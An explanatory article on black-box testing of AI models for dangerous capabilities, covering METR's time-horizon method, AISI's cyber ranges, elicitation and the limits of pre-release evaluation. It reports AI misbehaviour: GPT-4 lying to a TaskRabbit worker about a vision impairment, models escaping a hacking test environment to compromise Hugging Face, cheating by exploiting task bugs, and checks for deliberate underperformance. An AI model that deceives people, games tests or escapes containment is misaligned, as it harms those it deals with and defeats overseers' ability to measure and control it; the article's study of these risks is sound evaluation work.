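# Black-box testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities, and what it can miss

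## What is a black-box test for dangerous capabilities, and who runs it?

A black-box test for dangerous capabilities is an experiment in which testers judge an AI model only by what goes in and what comes out. They give the model a task related to a severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or correcting a faulty laboratory protocol for growing a virus. They usually also give it software tools, such as a command line for running programs, and then score what it does. They do not inspect the billions of numbers inside the model that produce its behaviour, and they usually do not train it further. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run many of these tests on their own models. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer, also run them, mostly through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

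### What the tests look for

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could enable severe harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno counts an ability as dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno compares the pathway to a ladder. An attacker starts with some rungs in place, such as money, training or a laboratory, the model adds others, and what matters is how many are still missing. A model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't supply centrifuges or uranium, so it would help an amateur little but might help a state that already has a nuclear industry more.

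Evaluators have concentrated on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous operation and the automation of AI research. For hacking, they test whether a model can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and keep its access to a network after breaking in. For weapons, they are concerned that a model could give guidance that someone could actually follow. Autonomous operation means that a model keeps itself running and supplied without human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), an early report from the evaluator METR, calls this "autonomous replication and adaptation". To qualify, a system must, among other things, be able to use money or other resources to obtain more computing power, but it need not be able to steal its own files or escape its developer. Automating AI research is less directly harmful, but it could bring more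 dangerous systems sooner and leave less time to check them. Some lists are longer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, also includes nuclear and radiological knowledge, psychological manipulation and deception.

A model's capability is what it can do when someone uses it well and it makes a full effort, while its propensity is what it tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction to separate evaluations for dangerous capabilities from evaluations for alignment, which test whether the model is inclined to use those capabilities to cause harm. An obedient model that helps a criminal write malicious code has a dangerous capability but no harmful tendency of its own.

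Tests for dangerous capabilities try to measure the most a model can do. The answers a typical user gets are a poor guide to what a determined criminal or a hostile government could get, because such people will try many prompts, build better tools and keep whatever works. If they obtain the model's files, they can also train it further. Shevlane and colleagues therefore propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned.

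Elicitation is everything testers do to bring out that best performance, which ordinary use may not show. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, gives carefully written prompts and access to outside tools as examples. Further training is another method.

How much testers can do depends on their access. With black-box access, they see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some extras, and white-box access lets testers inspect or alter the model's internals. Much of the outside testing in 2026 is, strictly speaking, grey-box. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning, which is the text it produces while working towards an answer, and a "railfree" version of the model. Evaluators usually call such a version helpful-only, meaning that it lacks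 the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. This matters a great deal when testing for dangerous capabilities, because when a model refuses, testers learn about its safeguards but almost nothing about its ability to do the task.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach it.

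### Who runs the tests

METR, a nonprofit, specialises in testing what models can do autonomously, especially on long software and research tasks. It takes no payment for evaluations, though it accepts free model access and computing credit from developers. Its public list of model evaluations has fifteen entries, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Developers were involved in all but three, which covered Chinese models, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen.

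The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a wider remit and a government's resources. It has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and describes its field as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and concentrates on national security. NIST, the department's standards agency, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

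CAISI's position has since become less settled. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A November 2026 Associated Press story, which ran on PBS News as *AP sources* and on ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

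Three private organisations each focus on a narrower area. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, so it studies models' propensities as much as their capabilities. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests models for biological knowledge and practical problem-solving skills that could help someone make a pathogen. Irregular, a security company, builds and runs hacking tests.

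Results reach the public mainly through system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes its pre-release evaluations and compares the model with the company's more capable Claude Fable 5. Outside evaluators also contribute passages to these cards. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and wrote a summary. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final wording. METR said it did not aim to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

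Developers also use the results to decide how to release a model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, which has stricter protections against theft and misuse, based on tests reported in the model's system card. OpenAI says that outside assessments have influenced its deployment decisions. It asks third parties to evaluate its models independently and to review its own methods, and it asks experts to try the model on real tasks from their field.

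Outside testing depends on developers' willingness to let evaluators in, often for short periods and with limited API access, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so it does not amount to an inspection regime. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information. METR changed no conclusions after the company's review, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding such work, though doubts remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute had already judged the science too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe.

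### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher. TIME reported that she left partly because she felt a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. She went on to lead ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, the team tested whether the two models could replicate themselves and gather resources.

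The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes the GPT-4 test. ARC put the model in a simple software loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money and an account with a language-model API, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people for small jobs. GPT-4 was ineffective at the overall task.

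In one famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The model came up with that excuse itself, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that ARC's researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit login and explicitly suggested hiring someone. Retellings tend to credit the model with the entire plan.

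The negative result came with major caveats. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on chosen examples), and it never had access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. The evaluators later stressed in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that they should not be considered to have "audited" either model and that the evaluations were informal pilots. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it renamed itself METR that December, according to METR's list of posts.

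In May 2023, Shevlane and 20 co-authors, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, proposed a programme for the young field of dangerous-capability testing. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, weapons acquisition, political strategy and "self-proliferation". They wanted developers to use test results when deciding whether to train a model, whether to release it and how well to guard it. They also warned that too much faith in the tests could lead a developer to release a risky model.

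Mary Phuong, one of the 21, led a team at Google DeepMind that carried out part of this programme on the company's Gemini 1.0 models. The team tested persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation and the models' ability to reason about themselves, and found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capability (Phuong et al., *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, 2024). OpenAI's results look similar. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o completed some steps of its replication tasks but scored 0% on the full tasks across 100 trials.

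In 2023, outside experts hired by OpenAI found GPT-4 poor at building working attacks on the software flaws it had identified. Later models have gone far beyond this. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Testers now have trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tried had failed, and METR could not establish an upper limit to its abilities from the tasks alone (METR, 2026). By the autumn, METR had tested the successor, Mythos 5.2, and considered it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that this model could fully automate AI research and development (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant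 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Success, failure and the difference between them

A success in these tests is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a test network by the route the testers meant to examine, it can break into networks of that kind, and no later experiment will change that. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the cause may be a clumsy prompt, a missing tool, too little time, or the model holding back.

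GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, shows that a test can miss capabilities even when nobody is hiding them. Shevlane and colleagues note that the model had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could improve its performance considerably. A careful tester who gave it reasoning problems before then would have accurately reported low scores and still underrated the model.

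For this reason, the Singapore Consensus treats the worst behaviour that an assessment uncovers as only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. It also says that established methods cannot provide high-confidence assurances about worst-case risk. Failing to elicit a dangerous capability is still some evidence that the model lacks it. That evidence is stronger after months of skilled effort on a helpful-only model than after an afternoon with the public version, though working out how much stronger requires some formal analysis. Testers would most like to know the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what their test drew out of a model and what someone else could draw out of it, but they can measure only what their own test drew out.

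## How is a test built, run and scored?

In November 2025, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR was concerned that a model might automate AI research, or might copy itself and keep running outside anyone's control. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones, partly because it found that the model could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method behind that figure. The method has many steps, and a mistake at any of them can affect the conclusion about risk.

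### From a threat to a set of tasks

To test directly whether a model can automate AI research, testers would have to give it a laboratory for several months, so they measure a narrower ability that the threat depends on. METR chose the length of the software tasks a model can complete, where length means the time a suitably skilled person would need. A model that can finish only five-minute tasks cannot run a research programme by itself, however much it knows.

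In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explained why the tasks are about software. The threats that worry METR most depend on programming, hacking and AI research, and developers put much of their effort into these skills. Programs that check code are also easier to write than programs that judge short stories.

This choice can miss a threat, since a model that was mediocre at programming but very good at manipulating people would get a low score. Length is also only one kind of difficulty. Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation might each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein answered that METR wants to keep expertise out of the measure as far as it can. Models could already answer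 olympiad mathematics questions that nearly everyone would fail, yet they still struggled with slightly complicated errands, and METR wanted to capture that weakness.

The tasks in a test are proxies for work that testers can't stage. Kwa and colleagues used 170. Sixty-six were single steps that take one to 30 seconds, such as choosing, from four file names, the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, security and machine-learning tasks that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. The remaining seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. An HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. METR had a person complete every task at least once to make sure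 it was possible.

A model may have seen a task or its solution in its training data, in which case success shows memory more than skill. METR therefore keeps most of its tasks private, but about 15% of the current suite is public. When METR (2026) excluded the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks. A few RE-Bench problems accounted for nearly all of the drop, so a few tasks can change the estimate substantially even if the model has not memorized them. METR suspected that the model was simply good at problems of that type.

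### Timing people

To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. On the HCAST tasks, the professionals worked in the same computer environment as the models, had their screens recorded to prevent cheating, and earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. About 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes.

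METR averages the times of successful attempts using the geometric mean, which limits the influence of very slow attempts. For times of one hour and four hours, it gives two hours, whereas the ordinary average would give two and a half. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that lacked a successful timed attempt. For the RE-Bench tasks, people had been told to get the best score they could, not to finish quickly. METR therefore set the length of these tasks at eight hours and used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark.

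These times are rough. METR later calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The errors matter most for the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone has overestimated its length. By one method, correcting for this would lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

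Ignoring people's failures has the opposite effect. If half the experts give up on a task, the times of the other half make it look easier than it is. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more robust than the horizon estimate for any one model.

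The length METR assigns to a task also depends on whose time it measures. Kwa and colleagues tried a few real issues from METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained it. A four-hour task is one that takes a competent newcomer four hours, and someone who already knows the code might finish it in under an hour.

### Running the model and marking its work

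A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, testers place it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model its instructions, runs each command it writes and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. The basic scaffold in Kwa and colleagues' experiments let models run Python programs and commands in Bash, a standard command line, and kept the history short enough for the model to read. It contained no hints for particular tasks.

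METR gave OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview a slightly different scaffold from its usual one because the models seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. With the usual scaffold, METR might have mistaken a poor match between model and software for a lack of ability. Developers can help prevent this mistake. For the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, the company's own scaffold. Prompts and computing budgets can also change scores.

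A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so METR usually runs eight attempts at each task. Eight attempts give a rough success rate but can easily miss a rare success. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts. An attacker who made a hundred attempts would almost certainly see it succeed at least once.

A program then marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. This makes results easy to combine but loses information. On the research problems, a model that makes real progress without reaching the pass mark usually gets the same zero as one that achieves nothing.

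Testers must also decide how to score a model that passes by exploiting a bug or breaking the task's rules. METR normally counts such attempts as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours under that rule, but more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

Testers read the transcripts to find out why a model failed, since the score doesn't show this. The transcripts record what the model wrote, what it ran and the results. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1 according to cause. Twelve of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of o1's. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task early or submitting an answer without checking it. Those sixteen attempts are weak evidence that o1 lacked the ability, since a prompt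 to keep going might have changed the outcome of some of them.

A large evaluation produces more transcripts than people can read closely, so METR (2025) had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. An AI reviewer can miss problems it was not told to look for, and its findings are reliable only if the model's written reasoning is a fair guide to what the model is doing. METR also had OpenAI fill in an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether anything could make the measurements misleading.

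### The time-horizon formula

The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's results. Let t be the time a task takes people, h the model's 50% horizon and p the probability that the model succeeds:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(β(log₂ t − log₂ h)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The slope β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, the effect of lengthening a task depends on the ratio of the new length to the old, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from ten to twenty.

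Take a model with h = 4 hours and β = 0.6. Each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of success by exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. It therefore succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 35% of eight-hour tasks and 77% of one-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is the value of t for which p = 0.8:

- 0.8 = 1 / (1 + exp(0.6(log₂ t − 2))), since log₂ 4 = 2
- exp(0.6(log₂ t − 2)) = 0.25
- 0.6(log₂ t − 2) = ln 0.25 ≈ −1.386
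- log₂ t ≈ 2 − 2.31 = −0.31
- t ≈ 0.81 hours, or about 48 minutes

A model can thus have a four-hour horizon and still fail one in five tasks that take a person 48 minutes. With a steeper slope of β = 1.2, the 80% horizon would be about 1 hour 48 minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be four hours. (The value of β depends on the base of the logarithm. METR's published formula for the 80% horizon uses natural logarithms, and there the curve in this example has a β of about 0.87.)

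METR fits the curve separately for each model, choosing the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar problems, such as building crosswords of different sizes, and a model that solves one will often solve the rest. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

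The horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warned against reading it as the time an AI can work alone. The model usually works much faster than a person would.

The curve doesn't always fit well. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, although the model solved nearly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. It also objects that people were drawing conclusions about the race between companies and countries from 14 tasks in the range that mattered.

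Oddly, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 when METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The few real failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. METR also fitted a range of other reasonable curves to the same results, and the 50% horizons they gave for this model differed by a factor of about 1.5.

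The same proportional increase in human time may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

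### Why the margin of error grows

METR reports each horizon with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by resampling. It draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It fits the curve to the resampled data and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

When a suite has few long tasks, these draws vary widely. Suppose only four tasks are long enough to challenge a model, and it solves two of them. If a computer draws four of these tasks at random, allowing repeats, it will get only solved tasks or only failed ones one time in eight. A draw with only solved tasks suggests that the model's limit lies beyond the longest tasks in the suite, but there is no way to tell from the data how far. With forty such tasks, twenty of them solved, a one-sided draw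 would almost never happen.

To estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can solve and others that it can't, as Understanding AI explains. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that models couldn't solve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite contained no task longer than 30 hours, so the top of that range comes from the assumed shape of the curve, not from any task the model attempted. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that researchers have more often had to guess how long the long tasks take humans.

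The remedy is to build more long tasks. This is slow because someone has to design and check each one, and preferably pay experts to spend days on it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite, and the revised estimates mostly stayed within the earlier intervals.

### From the score back to the threat

METR estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at between 75 and 350 minutes. It compared this with the trend for earlier models, its staff's impressions, tasks marked by hand and scores on other benchmarks, which broadly agreed. Moving from that estimate to "low risk" takes judgement, as there is no formula for it. The judgement rests on the gap between the top of the range, just under six hours, and the weeks or months of work in a real research project. The argument gets harder to make as that gap shrinks.

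Test tasks are also tidier than real work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, scarce resources and the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST tasks, each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length would predict. But models were improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

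Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap with real work is very large. He compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff's AI tools perform, and found the METR-style horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He inferred those horizons from a separate index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the direction agrees with the messiness results. If a suite exaggerates what models can do in practice, a low score on it is more reassuring and a high score less alarming. That holds only for threats that resemble messy office work, and breaking into a computer does not, because the attacker knows at once whether it worked.

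Testers can also judge a model's abilities by the kinds of mistakes it makes. When Claude Mythos 5 proved too strong for METR's hardest software tasks, METR noted that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research problem, chose poorly which measures of success to pursue. METR judged from these mistakes, the general trend and some information from Anthropic that Mythos 5 could probably not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

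### Other kinds of test

Long software tasks are one of several formats. Each suits a different part of the path from a model's knowledge to actual harm.

| Format | What happens | Measures well | Measures badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | The model answers questions written by specialists | Specialist knowledge, quickly and cheaply | Carrying out a plan and recovering from mistakes |
| Short hacking puzzles | The model finds a flaw in a small prepared system and retrieves a hidden piece of text | Individual technical skills, with clear proof of success | Choosing a target, linking many steps, staying undetected |
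| Cyber ranges | The model attacks a simulated network of several machines | Linking steps into a full attack; partial progress is visible | Attacks on well-defended networks, unless the range includes active defenders |
| Long software tasks | The model works alone on a project that takes a person hours | Sustained work, on a scale that people understand | Vague goals, teamwork, results that no program can check |
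| Uplift trials | People attempt a task, some with a model's help and some without | The difference a model makes to its users | Small or rare effects; the newest models, since trials take months |

Question sets are most useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities. A model that does badly on good virology questions, even when it isn't refusing to answer, is unlikely to guide an amateur through a difficult procedure. Once models do well, testers learn little more from question sets. Rein helped write GPQA, a set of roughly doctoral-level science questions, and by late 2025 he considered it mostly saturated, meaning that the best models already solved nearly all the solvable questions.

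The hacking puzzles are called capture-the-flag challenges, after the hidden text, or "flag", that proves a break-in. Each is designed to have a solution, so the model knows there is a flaw to find, while an attacker facing a real company does not. Testers can use expert judgement to relate puzzle scores to harm. Kwa and colleagues cite a study in which security specialists related scores on Cybench, a public collection of these puzzles, to the ability to develop malicious software independently. A cyber range requires less guesswork because the model has to carry out an attack from one machine to the next, but a range takes far more work to build than a puzzle.

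Uplift trials come closest to measuring what matters for misuse, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Asking users is no substitute. METR ran a randomised trial with open-source programmers and, as Filan recalled on AXRP, they turned out to be bad at estimating how much AI had helped them. A weapons trial cannot ethically or legally go all the way to the harmful result, so researchers use harmless laboratory procedures that require similar skills. Results for novices may not hold for trained scientists.

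### The terms of a pre-release test

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, is an example of outside testers working within a developer's terms. METR had 10 business days of API access under an unpaid agreement. It tried to determine whether the model would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. It did not assess whether the model was aligned.

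METR ran five hard tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests reasoning about abstract arguments that have no single checkable answer. Five is far fewer than the roughly 230 tasks in the time-horizon suite, but the suite's easier tasks would have revealed little about such a capable model.

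Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary, so a reader can't tell from the published text what, if anything, the company changed. METR did approve everything in the published version.

With so little time, testers rely on what the developer tells them. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, it relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks. It supplemented these with its own tests, including Sunlight, in which a model carries out open-ended research and writes a report. The limit was again ten business days, but this time METR could see the model's reasoning. A short outside test like this may not reveal that a developer's figures are wrong or selective.

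The results can also be old by the time the public sees them. METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them on November 9. By then it had finished a broader study of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and referred readers to that study instead.

Common standards for evaluations are only beginning to appear. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to two, STREAM and AEF-1. STREAM lists what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations were rigorous, and so far covers chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.

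## What have the tests found about hacking and long autonomous tasks?

By the end of 2026, the best models could break into a well-protected test network with no human help, and METR had too few hard software tasks to find the limit of what these models could do alone. Both abilities had grown quickly. In November 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at under three hours, and no model had yet completed either of AISI's two simulated network attacks. There is much less evidence about how these models would do against a company whose security staff fight back, or on projects where it takes months to learn whether a decision was right.

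### Short hacking tasks

AISI tests individual hacking skills with a set of self-contained exercises called the narrow cyber suite. In each, a model must find a weakness in a target system and exploit it. Some exercises involve web applications, and others involve reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that each exercise is rated by the time a security expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates time horizons much as METR does for software, but focuses on the 80% horizon.

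AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Under that limit, it estimated the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The newer estimate starts in late 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It rests on only a few models, but leaving out any one gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated from METR's results that the horizon for software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months over the same period, so the fast growth is probably not specific to AISI's exercises.

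Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth, partly because it was running out of hard exercises. The suite has only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. As in METR's suite, so few failures on long exercises make the horizon hard to estimate.

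AISI keeps the token limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, although it says the limit understates what the models can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so the doubling time at a fixed token budget may understate the speed of progress.

### Attacks on a whole network

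An attacker has to combine many such skills, remember what has already worked and recover from dead ends. AISI built two cyber ranges to test this. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. In both, the attacker starts with a foothold inside a network that nobody is defending.

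AISI's paper on the ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest of the seven, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, more than two thirds of the total, but AISI estimated that an expert would need only about six hours for them, out of 14 for the entire attack. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole range to about 20 hours. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third.

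Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved further on capture-the-flag puzzles and more significantly on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

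AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a different point in its development. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, two equally able models would produce a gap at least this large in the newer checkpoint's favour more than one time in ten. The Cooling Tower completions are stronger evidence that the newer checkpoint was better, because every earlier model had failed it.

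The difference between checkpoints matters for pre-release testing because outside evaluators often get a model while its developer is still working on it. A result for "Mythos Preview" could describe either checkpoint. AISI concluded that later checkpoints of one model can noticeably change its estimate of what the best AI systems can do, even without a new release.

Both ranges were easy in that their designers had built in a series of weaknesses that led to the goal, so a model that searched thoroughly enough would find a way through.

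### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the first results on December 1, 2026. The range simulates a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can discover and exploit a route through a network where nobody deliberately left one.

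The network has three parts, for corporate, management and research systems, each with its own user accounts. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate computer for administrators' most sensitive work, and software on each machine that blocks suspicious activity. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave them no guidance on how.

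OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model that AISI included for comparison, failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is at least about 78%.

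The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and used $168 of computing, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and used $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

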